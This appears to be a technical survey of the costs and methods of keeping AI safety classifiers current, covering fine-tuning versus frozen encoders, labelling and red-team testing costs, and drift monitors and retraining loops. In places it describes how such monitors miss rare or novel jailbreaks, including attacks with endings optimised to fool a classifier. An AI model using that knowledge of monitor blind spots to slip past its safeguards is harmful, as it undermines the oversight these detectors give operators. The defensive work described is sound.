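The amounts of money are small, despite the ratio of 470. Assume that a modern data-centre accelerator rents for $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100. Fully fine-tuning the 125M encoder would then take 24 seconds and cost 2 cents, and a year of weekly retraining would cost about $3. The 3B detector would take 10 minutes and cost 49 cents the first time, and about $78 over the year.

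Real training runs can be much slower. In *Selective Fine-Tuning of GPT Architectures for Parameter-Efficient Clinical Text Classification*, Irany and Akwafuo (2026) fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator. One epoch over 35,000 radiology reports of up to 512 tokens took 35 minutes. By the approximation above, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 6.3 × 10¹² per second, roughly a sixtieth of the assumed speed. At that rate, the 125M detector would take 26 minutes and cost $1.30, the 3B detector would take about 10 hours and cost $31, and a year of weekly updates to the 3B detector would cost about $5,000.

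*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) gives a better guide to the price of a single run. The researchers trained a 400-million-parameter encoder to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 training prompts and one epoch. Thirty runs, half with LoRA and half with full fine-tuning, took 7.14 hours on rented RTX 4090 graphics cards, or about 14 minutes each, including testing each classifier on more than 57,000 prompts. The whole project used 109 hours of rented time for $88.60, so at that rate one run cost about 19 cents.

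### Measured comparisons of heads and full fine-tuning

Irany and Akwafuo also trained only a head on the same GPT-2, which took 12.8 minutes per epoch. Full fine-tuning took 2.75 times as long, close to the factor of 3 that the formulas predict when head-only training runs every text through the encoder again in each epoch. Over ten epochs, full fine-tuning would take almost six hours. A team that stored the embeddings after one pass could finish in about 13 minutes, plus the time to fit the head.

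Training only the head gave 67.5% accuracy, against 96.2% for full fine-tuning. Labelling every report negative would have done almost as well, since 67% of the reports were negative. Irany and Akwafuo report the same learning rate, 0.00002, for all their training, which may be too small to move a new head far from its starting point. Their timings are better evidence than their accuracy figures. Training only the head and the last of the 12 transformer blocks took 15.0 minutes per epoch and reached 91.0% accuracy.

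*Why Freeze the Encoder?* (2025) found a similar ratio on records of user behaviour. Fine-tuning took 2.2 times as long per epoch as training with a frozen encoder and used 1.9 times as much peak memory, again without storing embeddings.

When a team trains a small head on stored embeddings, most of the time goes to encoding the text. *BarrierSteer* (2026) follows the same steps, though its task isn't classification: it trains small networks on a language model's activations to steer the model away from harmful replies. On two Nvidia H200s, extracting the activations took 15 to 25 minutes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and training on them took 2 to 4 minutes. For a 9-billion-parameter model, extraction took 45 to 60 minutes and training took 5 to 10.

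Published speedups often exclude the time needed to compute embeddings. In *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026), training a RoBERTa-sized classifier on another model's embeddings took 0.6% as long as one LoRA epoch on a 1-billion-parameter Llama. That figure doesn't appear to include computing the embeddings, and the classifier scored 4% to 15% below the fine-tuned Llama.

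Sun and colleagues report that adding a text generator to their frozen detector takes a few seconds, against 50 minutes for a full retrain on about 94,000 texts. The same doubt applies to this figure. The new generator's texts would be about a sixth of the total. If the full retrain ran for five epochs, encoding those texts once should take about half a minute, so the few seconds probably cover only training the head. Even with encoding included, the update would be much faster than a full retrain. Training the encoder initially took 29 minutes, and a team has to repeat that training whenever it refreshes the encoder.

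Retraining only a small head costs less than fine-tuning the whole transformer, but it may also be less accurate. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) tested both on nine text classification datasets. A probe on the encoder's last layer averaged 91.1% accuracy, and full fine-tuning averaged 94.5%. The gap ranged from 0.3 points on BBC news topics to 6.3 on film review sentiment. But the paper's own classifiers, written by a language model, averaged 94.9% with the encoder still frozen. Most of the simple probe's disadvantage therefore came from the head, and a team that builds a better head may not need to fine-tune.

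### LoRA

LoRA training takes about 4PTe operations because it skips the gradients for the original weights. For the 125M example, that is 6.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, two-thirds as many as full fine-tuning and eight times as many as the frozen encoding.

The saving in memory is larger. Full fine-tuning with Adam keeps four numbers per weight, or 16 bytes, so a 3B-parameter detector needs 48 GB before counting activations. With LoRA, it needs 12 GB for the original weights and little more for the added matrices, so training may fit on a much cheaper GPU.

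LoRA is more sensitive to its settings than full fine-tuning. With the learning rates that Alderete and colleagues had fixed in advance, the encoder scored 82.6% with LoRA and 84.6% with full fine-tuning. They then tried six learning rates for each method, running each rate five times. With the best rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference small enough to ignore. At 19 cents a run, those 60 runs would cost about $11. A team could probably keep the same rates for later updates unless its data changed a lot.

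### The price of labels

Alderete and colleagues used prompts that already had human labels from an earlier project, Aegis 2.0. Its 12 annotators gave each item at least three labels and agreed 74% of the time. If a reviewer earns $20 an hour and judges one text a minute, three judgements cost $1, so labelling the 23,076 different prompts in the training set would cost about $23,000. Fine-tuning on them cost 19 cents.

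An update with 500 new texts would cost $500 in labels and at most a few dollars in computing for the 125M encoder. Labels for weekly updates would cost $26,000 a year. Fully retraining the 3B detector every week would cost about a fifth as much as the labels, even at the slow speed of the GPT-2 experiment.

The number of labels each method needs therefore matters most. If a frozen encoder needed 1,000 more labels than a fine-tuned one to catch the same share of attacks, those labels would cost $1,000 and cancel the savings on computing. Fine-tuning's advantage can disappear when there are very few labels. *Signals and Queries* (2026) gave its classifiers 20 labelled examples for each policy. A logistic regression on a small frozen encoder found 91% of the relevant texts, and 32% of the texts it selected were relevant. Fine-tuning the encoder before fitting the regression gave 90% and 31%.

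A large language model can supply labels for much less. *GradReason* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 5 at half those prices. If the rules and the text take 1,000 tokens and the verdict takes 100, one label would cost 0.6 cents from Opus 5.5 or 0.3 cents from Sonnet 5, and 500 labels would cost $3 or $1.50. Unlike the detector's own labels, these add outside judgement, but people still have to check them. Having people review a tenth of the texts would add $50.

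Training on a model's output may also break its vendor's terms. Nakajima and Mizuno left Claude models out of their study because of Anthropic's requirements and their planned use of the output.

Detectors of machine-written text are an exception because they don't need reviewers to label examples. At Sonnet 5's prices, rewriting 3,164 abstracts in two steps would cost about $25, assuming 950 tokens of input and 600 of output for each abstract. Labels then cost so little that computing can become a noticeable part of the total.

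### The price of validation

Every update needs testing, whether the team changed 769 weights or 125 million, but the computation required depends on the method. Suppose a team sets its threshold on 5,000 human abstracts, as Nakajima and Mizuno did for most of their detectors, and checks it on 791 rewrites from each of 23 LLM versions. Running those 23,000 texts through the 125M-parameter encoder takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, nearly a third as many as training it. A fine-tuned encoder must process them all again after each update. With a frozen encoder, the team can score the stored embeddings of the same texts with almost no computation.

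Checking false positives takes little human time, because people read only the requests that the new detector flags. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the false positive rate is 1%, the detector will flag about 110 of 10,000 recent requests, which cost $110 to review at the assumed price. Missed attacks are harder to count because almost all unflagged requests are harmless, so the team needs a separate collection of labelled attacks or people who try to create new ones.

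Testers like these are expensive. Anthropic's tests of the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* took more than 1,700 hours. If we again assume that testers earn $50 an hour, that is more than $85,000. Short tests can miss serious problems. In Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each of four jailbreaks that worked on every target question. In the single classifier that replaced the pair, they found one after 100 hours. No team would repeat tests on that scale for a weekly update, so teams have to decide which changes are large enough to need them.

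The wider tests are still necessary when a classifier does well on familiar data. Alderete and colleagues fully fine-tuned an encoder and compared it with an 8-billion-parameter language model that they only prompted. On prompts like the encoder's training data, the encoder was more accurate, at 84.6% against 76.8%. But it flagged 27% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, while the prompted model flagged 2.6%. Public test sets like this one are already labeled, so a team can rerun them after each update for a few cents of computing.

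### Why a frozen encoder costs the same to serve

A deployed classifier may be retrained once a week or once a month, but it runs on every request. The encoder has to process each new text before the head can score it, so a frozen encoder needs as much compute per request as a fine-tuned one of the same size. In *Why Freeze the Encoder?*, the frozen and fine-tuned models each took about 55 minutes to process the validation data when both encoded their inputs during the run.

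Training takes six operations per weight per token and serving takes two, so training on T tokens for e epochs takes as much compute as serving 3Te tokens. For the worked example, that is 39 million tokens, or 39,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each. This figure does not depend on the size of the encoder. A service with 10 million such requests a day would use more compute on six minutes of traffic than on fully retraining the detector.

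The table below compares the cost of serving those 10 million requests on the same assumed accelerator at $3 an hour. The probe is the one from *Constitutional Classifiers++* that reads all 46 layers of its host model. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model.

| Detector | Operations per token | Accelerators needed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a host that already runs | 3.8 × 10⁵ | 0.0001 | $0.01 |
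| 125M encoder, frozen or fine-tuned | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 0.07 | $5 |
| 3B encoder, frozen or fine-tuned | 6.0 × 10⁹ | 1.7 | $125 |
| 27B judge | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 16 | $1,125 |

The judge would cost more than this in practice, since it also has to read the moderation rules and write a verdict. Kramár and colleagues note that a judge about as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of running the service. The probe's price applies only if the host model is already running. A team that ran a 3B language model just to read its activations would also have to pay for running that model.

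These prices are also idealized. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of serving several jailbreak detectors at Amazon's rates. The cheapest, a linear classifier on word counts that needs no encoder or graphics card, cost about $1.70 per 10 million requests. A DeBERTa fine-tuned with LoRA cost about $77, or 45 times as much, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma cost $136, or 80 times as much. The DeBERTa's cost is about 15 times the table's figure for a 125M encoder, probably because real servers are idle much of the time.

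Word-count classifiers can be even cheaper to run than a head on a frozen encoder, but they are risky when attacks change. One that combines decision trees came within one point of Gemma's F1 on familiar kinds of jailbreak, at about a fifth of the price. On attacks from sources missing from the training data, the word-count classifiers labeled 72% harmless with high confidence. A cascade would have missed those attacks too, because it escalates only the inputs its first classifier is uncertain about.

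Cascades can also be more expensive than expected, because the first stage runs on every exchange. In Anthropic's cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers, the first stage cost a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, but it still accounted for 77% of the total cost. Replacing it with a probe that costs almost nothing to run and passes on 5.5% of traffic cuts the total to about an eighth, which matches the eightfold saving that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports.

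### Sharing an encoder, and what to store

Freezing the encoder can reduce the compute needed to serve several detectors, because they can share it. Ten heads for ten kinds of harm need only one pass through the 125M-parameter encoder for each request, or 2.5 × 10⁸ operations per token. Ten separately fine-tuned encoders need ten times that. The 23 detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno ran side by side would need little more compute than one if they were heads on a shared encoder, though nobody has shown that such heads would be as accurate.

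Separate copies also take up memory. At four bytes per weight, each copy of a 3B encoder takes 12 GB, so ten copies take 120 GB, more than a typical 80 GB accelerator holds. LoRA reduces the memory needed because ten tasks could share one copy of the original weights and keep ten small adapters. The adapter that Alderete and colleagues trained has 8.1 million weights, or about 32 MB, compared with 1.6 GB for their whole encoder. But each adapter changes the embedding, so the server still has to run the encoder once per task, and LoRA doesn't save computation the way shared heads do.

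Storing one embedding of 768 numbers for each of a million texts takes only about 3 GB at four bytes per number. The texts themselves may need less, about 2 GB if each is 512 tokens of English, or roughly 2,000 characters. If the team keeps a vector for every token so that it can try other ways of pooling, the same texts take about 1.6 TB.

The running sums that Sun and colleagues keep for six classes take up 782 MiB at full precision. Storing them at lower precision and merging the classes reduced this to 46 MiB with no loss of F1, but the team can then no longer add texts to an old class.

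Storing embeddings saves little money with a small encoder. At the assumed speed, re-encoding a million 512-token texts with the 125M encoder takes about five minutes and costs about 27 cents. Stored embeddings are more useful for a large encoder, or when the team has to delete its users' messages.

### What a slow update costs

While a team prepares an update, the old detector keeps missing attacks that the updated one would catch. The number of these extra misses is the number of new attacks per day, times the drop in the miss rate, times the delay in days. Suppose 10 million requests a day include 10,000 harmful ones, and 500 of these use a new jailbreak. If the old detector misses 80% of the 500 and the updated one will miss 10%, each day of delay lets through 350 more attacks, or about 15 an hour.

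Three or four of those misses happen during a 14-minute training run, and almost 150 during a 10-hour run on a 3B detector. Labelling can take longer than either. Collecting three judgements on each of 500 texts takes 25 hours of work. A team of five reviewers would finish in five hours, and about 73 more attacks would get through in that time. A frozen encoder therefore saves useful time when full fine-tuning takes hours, but very little when it takes minutes.

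An update released too early can also do harm. If the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% because the team skipped a check, the detector will wrongly flag about 10,000 more requests a day. To save time without taking that risk, the team can release a quick head trained on the first labels, with a strict threshold, while reviewers finish the rest.

### When each option is cheaper

A head is the cheapest choice when it uses the outputs of a host model that is already running, or when many tasks share one encoder. It is also a sensible first choice when only a few dozen labeled examples exist, since fine-tuning the whole transformer may cost more without improving accuracy. When a team runs a small encoder for just one classifier, freezing the encoder saves at most a few dollars per update, so the choice should depend on accuracy.

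Full fine-tuning takes less compute overall if it lets a busy service use a smaller encoder. Encoding 6,328 texts once with a frozen 3B model takes twice as many operations as fully fine-tuning a 125M encoder on them for four epochs. At later updates with 500 new texts, the frozen 3B model saves training compute, but the extra compute needed to serve it cancels the saving after about 1,600 requests of 1,000 tokens. Whether the smaller encoder can match the larger one depends on the task. In the jailbreak experiment by Piet and colleagues, the adapted TinyLlama did almost as well with human labels as a head on a frozen Llama three times its size.

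LoRA makes sense when the encoder is too large to fine-tune fully in the available memory, or when a team needs different features for several tasks that each receive little traffic.

A prompted language model is cheapest when requests are few and the rules change often. Sonnet 5 costs 0.3 cents per request, so using it for about 170,000 requests costs as much as buying 500 human labels. If Sonnet 5 labels the 500 texts instead and the team pays people to check 50 of them, a trained classifier becomes cheaper after about 17,000 requests.

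## How to tell that a classifier needs retraining

A team that can refit a head in an hour gains little from that speed if it takes a month to notice that the old head has gotten worse. The outdated detector in the earlier example lets through 350 extra attacks a day, which adds up to 10,500 in a month.

Only labels show directly that a classifier has lost accuracy, and they arrive late because someone has to read the texts first. The classifier's confidence is a poor substitute because it stayed high on wrong answers when Sahoo and colleagues simulated an encoder change.

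### What a random audit can detect

When harmful requests are rare, a random audit can easily miss a drop in a classifier's true positive rate (TPR). Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers label a random 10,000. The sample will contain about ten harmful requests, give or take about three. If the TPR has fallen from 98% to 94.5%, the expected number of harmful requests in the sample that the classifier missed rises from 0.2 to 0.55. Even after the drop, 57% of audits with ten harmful requests would contain none that the classifier missed.

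A larger fall in the true positive rate (TPR) is also easy to overlook. At a TPR of 88%, an audit with ten harmful texts still has no misses 28% of the time. The team could treat a single miss as an alarm, but a healthy classifier with a TPR of 98% would set off that alarm in 18% of audits.

The team needs about 520 harmful texts (0.945 × 0.055 / 0.01²) to measure a TPR near 94.5% with a standard error of one percentage point. Finding them by random sampling means labelling about 520,000 requests, which would cost $520,000 at the $1 per text assumed earlier. The FPR is much easier to measure, because almost every request in the audit is harmless.

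### Sampling by score band

Reviewers find more harmful texts if they label more of the high-scoring requests. The team then has to weight each label by the number of requests it represents. The numbers in this table are invented and cover one million requests.

| Score | Requests | Labelled | Harmful texts found | Requests per label | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more (flagged) | 11,000 | 1,000 | 86 | 11 | 946 |
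| 0.3 to 0.8 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Below 0.3 | 969,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 194 | 0 |

The same 10,000 labels now include 95 harmful texts instead of about ten. The estimated TPR is 946/(946 + 45), or 95.5%.

The estimate depends heavily on the lowest band. If reviewers had found one harmful text there, it would have counted as 194 missed attacks, and the estimated TPR would have been 80%. Even though they found none in 5,000, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 5,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 581 missed attacks in the band and a TPR of 60%. Sampling by score is therefore good at measuring attacks that the classifier nearly caught, but poor at finding new kinds that get very low scores. To find those, the team could search the low band with an independent detector, such as a prompted LLM, and have people review the texts it flags.

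Large platforms use similar methods to estimate how often users see forbidden content. Meta samples more heavily where violations are more common, and rare violations require very large samples, according to the *prevalence metric* page on its transparency site. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that produces daily estimates by having an LLM label the sample, using a prompt that experts have reviewed. Labelling can still be too expensive and slow to repeat for every arm and segment of every experiment, as Xu, Paek and colleagues at Pinterest report in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026).

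Reviewers don't always finish the sample, and the texts they skip are rarely random. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) gives the example of a platform that reviews the highest-scoring videos first to remove bad ones quickly. The unreviewed videos then tend to have low scores, which biases a simple average of the reviewed videos. Weighting the average for each score band by the band's share of all traffic corrects this if the reviewed and unreviewed videos within a band are alike.

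### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

Scores need no reviewers, so a team can watch them continuously. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures how much a recent set of scores differs from a reference set. F(x) is the share of scores in a set that are at or below x, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two sets at any x:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Suppose each set has 100 scores. In the reference set, 90 are at or below 0.2, but in the recent set only 70 are. The gap at 0.2 is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, and if no other score has a larger gap, D is 0.20. For two sets of n scores, the 5% critical value is about 1.36 × √(2/n), or 0.19 when n is 100. A D of 0.20 is slightly above that, so the change is significant at the 5% level.

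The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison. A monitor that tests 20 separate windows against that critical value has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Monitors usually slide the window forward one score at a time, so successive windows share most of their scores and this formula doesn't apply. Leong instead set the threshold by simulation. He ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest D in each, and chose the 97th percentile of those maxima.

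In one of Leong's experiments, calibrating the monitor on harmless prompts gave a threshold of 0.29 when the reference set and the window each held 100 scores. Enlarging the reference set to 500 scores lowered the threshold to 0.19. The monitor then detected a gradual shift to a mixture with 30% paraphrased harmful prompts in all ten streams, up from four. This improvement is easy to make because the 400 extra scores take almost no space to store.

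Even a well-calibrated KS monitor can't detect rare attacks. If a new jailbreak accounts for 500 of 10 million daily requests, it can change D by at most 0.00005. The critical value for comparing two full days of that traffic is about 0.0006, more than ten times as large. If the classifier scores the new attacks the same way as harmless requests, D doesn't change.

In Leong's simulations, a KS monitor with a window of 100 detected the shift in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of the prompts came from the new distribution. CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small deviations from the usual score, needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to raise an alarm. Its false alarm rate on varied traffic is unknown because it raised an alarm on nearly every harmless stream in one of Leong's runs and on 6.6% in another, and he could not reconcile the two.

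### Leong's shift-detection study

Leong's main experiment tested the KS monitor on four classifiers: two fine-tuned DeBERTa models with 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion and ShieldGemma with 9 billion. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
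- harmful requests placed inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with endings that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier

Leong ran 800 tests, using 20 random seeds and two window sizes. A test counted as successful if the monitor raised its alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor succeeded in 694 tests, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams, so the 106 failures were due to false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream. These figures come from a rerun of every test after Leong fixed two errors in the code. The success rate before the fixes was 86.6%.

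With a window of 100, the average delay in detecting a shift was 39.7 prompts, but it varied with the combination of classifier and shift. Detecting the switch to Singlish took 94 prompts with Llama Guard's scores and 32 with the main DeBERTa model's. Detecting the optimised endings took 28 prompts with Llama Guard's scores and 37 with DeBERTa's. A delay measured on one classifier may therefore be a poor estimate of the delay on another.

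Leong cautions that the experiment measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones were mostly harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave every new attack a high score would also set off the alarm. In the long-text condition, the software cut each prompt to its first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 prompts contained only harmless text. The monitor still succeeded in 78% to 95% of those tests, depending on the classifier. An alarm is therefore enough reason to label a sample of recent texts, but not to retrain.

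Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also sets off alarms. Leong calibrated a DeBERTa monitor on prompts from one dataset, then ran it on a harmless mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Recalibrating on a sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. A team should therefore calibrate its monitor on its own traffic rather than on the classifier's training data.

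### Adapting the threshold without labels

Leong also tested whether a system could adapt its decision threshold after an alarm, without waiting for new labels. The method, conformal prediction, starts with older texts whose labels are known. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the classifier's score for the correct label, then finds a cut-off q that about 90% of these values don't exceed. For a new text, it keeps every label for which 1 minus the score is at most q. If exactly one label remains, the system uses it. If both or neither remain, the system abstains, and the team could send the text to a reviewer. As long as the new texts resemble the old ones, the kept labels include the correct one about 90% of the time, a share called the coverage.

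After a shift, the method recalculates q with more weight on the old texts that most resemble the new traffic. To set the weights, it trains a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones and converts the result into values between 0.1 and 10. Leong had only a few hundred texts, each with an embedding of at least 768 numbers, and for three of the four classifiers the regression separated old from new almost perfectly. Every old text therefore received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights leave q almost unchanged, so the adaptation did very little, and it produced no error message.

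Leong repaired this by first reducing each embedding to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. He did not measure the repair's effect on coverage for the other shifts or record how often the system abstained. A text for which both labels remain always counts as covered, so some of the gain may come from leaving more decisions to people.

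### Empty replies from reasoning models

A team that uses a prompted LLM as its classifier can lose accuracy because it set the output token limit too low. Reasoning models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and the limit covers both. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the reply is empty.

Leong asked three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of them returned any scores. With 500 tokens, each scored at least 99 prompts and perfectly separated the harmful ones from the harmless.

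The consequences depend on how the software handles an empty reply. Leong's code scored it as 1, which caused false positives, while software that scored it as 0 would let every attack through. A drift alarm might not go off in the second case. If the model normally gives harmless requests a score of 0 and only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, replacing every score with 0 changes D by only about 0.001.

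A token limit that works on harmless test prompts can still fail on attacks. o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens to return a score for half of the simple harmless prompts, and 117 for half of the harmful prompts with optimised endings. At a limit of 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve predicts a score for nearly every harmless prompt, but only 13% of the attacks got one. The attacks were also longer, so it isn't clear whether their length or their content required more reasoning. In either case, retraining would not help. The remedy is to treat empty replies as errors, retry them with a higher limit and track how often they occur.

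### Retraining by calendar, alarm or event

The simplest way to decide when to retrain is to follow a fixed schedule. This requires no drift detection, but it wastes updates when nothing has changed and responds late to sudden changes. In *A Framework for Monitoring and Retraining Language Models in Real-World Applications*, Kasundra, Schulz and colleagues (2023) compared a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by measured performance. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to assign 35 labels to legal documents from before 2019, then simulated its deployment on documents from 2019 and 2020.

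One policy retrained the classifier every six months. The other checked its F1 on the latest four weeks of documents every week, and retrained after four consecutive checks showed a fall of more than 5% from the original level. The second policy gave a higher average F1 in all four comparisons. In two of them, it also retrained at least three times as often, so extra training may explain the gain. In the other two, both policies retrained three times, and the second still did better by 1.0 and 3.2 points. But it relied on correct labels for every recent document, which a team looking for jailbreaks doesn't have.

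A drift alarm can work without labels for current data. In *Towards Need-Based Spoken Language Understanding Model Updates*, Do, Gaspers and colleagues (2022) used one to decide which of Amazon Alexa's language models to retrain. They took past releases for which they knew whether errors had risen, and trained a small classifier to predict this from signals that need no labels, such as changes in the models' average confidence and in the embeddings of users' requests. In offline tests, 76% of one group of models that it marked as not needing retraining had not gotten worse, compared with 45% of models picked at random.

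In a 10-day live test, the system left about half the models in place and cut the cost of GPU training by 46.4%, with no significant rise in errors. However, the test had no comparison group in which every model stayed the same, so none of the models may have needed retraining during the test. Do and colleagues also point out that unsupervised drift signals don't show how much performance has fallen. Their method needs a history of labelled releases, which a new service won't have.

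The third trigger is a known event, such as a new text generator, a new encoder or host model, a rewritten moderation rule or a published jailbreak. For detectors of machine text, this is the best trigger, because the team can generate labelled test texts on the day a new generator is released. Comparing the new generator's vocabulary with that of earlier ones may give an even earlier warning. The team should test the detector before retraining it, since Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors still worked well on most new versions. With a new encoder, however, the team should at least reset the threshold before switching.

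An event can trigger retraining only if the team hears about it. A vendor may change a hosted model without notice, or attackers may share a jailbreak privately. The team can detect a model change by sending the same hundred texts to the service every day and comparing the embeddings or scores with earlier ones. Because the texts are fixed, a difference larger than the service's usual variation means that something upstream has changed. Private jailbreaks are harder to discover and require audits or people who look for new attacks.

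### Testing an update before deployment

A validation gate is a set of tests that a retrained classifier must pass before it replaces the current one. Kasundra and colleagues compared the two versions on a new test set after each update. In their best-performing setup, they drew the training and test data for each update only from newly acquired documents. This kind of test can show whether a classifier has adapted to recent texts, but not whether it has catastrophically forgotten what it learned from older ones.

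The gate therefore needs older attacks as well as new ones. A fixed set makes it possible to compare updates made months apart. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) uses an expert-curated set as a stable benchmark while content and models change. If the moderation rules change, someone has to relabel the affected texts in the set, or the gate will reject classifiers for following the new rules.

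Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested a complete loop of alarm, labelling, retraining and validation in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. They left Llama Guard 3 unchanged and trained two small heads on its activations. One estimates the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. The system reverses a verdict if its estimated probability of being wrong is above 50%.

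To simulate drift, the researchers gradually added texts from a category of harm that the heads had not been trained on, until these made up 30% of the traffic. A monitor based on the heads' error estimates raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic and about 420 of its texts would have arrived. A KS monitor also raised an alarm in every run, at a median of 13.4%. On 90 clean streams, it raised no false alarms, while the heads' monitor raised 14. The simple KS test was a reasonable choice, but both monitors needed far more harmful traffic than the 1 in 1,000 assumed above.

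After an alarm, the loop worked as follows:

1. Label: the system obtained labels for 300 recent texts. In this experiment, they came from GPT-5-nano applying a written policy.
2. Refit: it retrained the two heads on those labels and left Llama Guard unchanged.
3. Test: it compared the result with the performance before the drift, using another 300 labelled texts. The new heads passed if the TPR was no more than 5 points lower and the FPR no more than 5 points higher.
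4. Repeat: if they failed, it labelled 300 more texts and tried again, up to four attempts in total.
5. Escalate: if all four attempts failed, the next step was to fine-tune Llama Guard itself.

New heads passed in 79 of the 100 runs, with a median of 600 labels, including those for the test. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, 87 runs passed and 13 still failed.

Sandoval and Topcu tried fine-tuning in one of those 13 cases. It raised Llama Guard's TPR by 6.3 points, but in four of five training runs the model blocked too many harmless texts. After they refitted a head on the fine-tuned model's activations, all five versions met the standard on a larger test set. This supports trying a new head first and fine-tuning only if that fails, but one case is little evidence of how often fine-tuning would work.

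Only 44 of the 79 updates that passed the gate raised the TPR, and the median change was 1.4 points. The test was also too small to apply the gate's limit reliably, because each TPR estimate had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. With a standard error of 5 points, an update whose true TPR was 8 points too low would still pass about 27% of the time. A stricter gate needs hundreds of labelled attacks, which a team can collect over time and reuse.

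The researchers also ran five sequences in which one new category followed another. After each successful update, they added the latest category to the monitor's reference traffic so that it would stop triggering alarms. Two of the five sequences ended with a category that raised no alarm. Because the system requested labels only after an alarm, it could not determine whether the classifier was missing the new harm. A small audit on a fixed schedule would have provided some labels even without an alarm.
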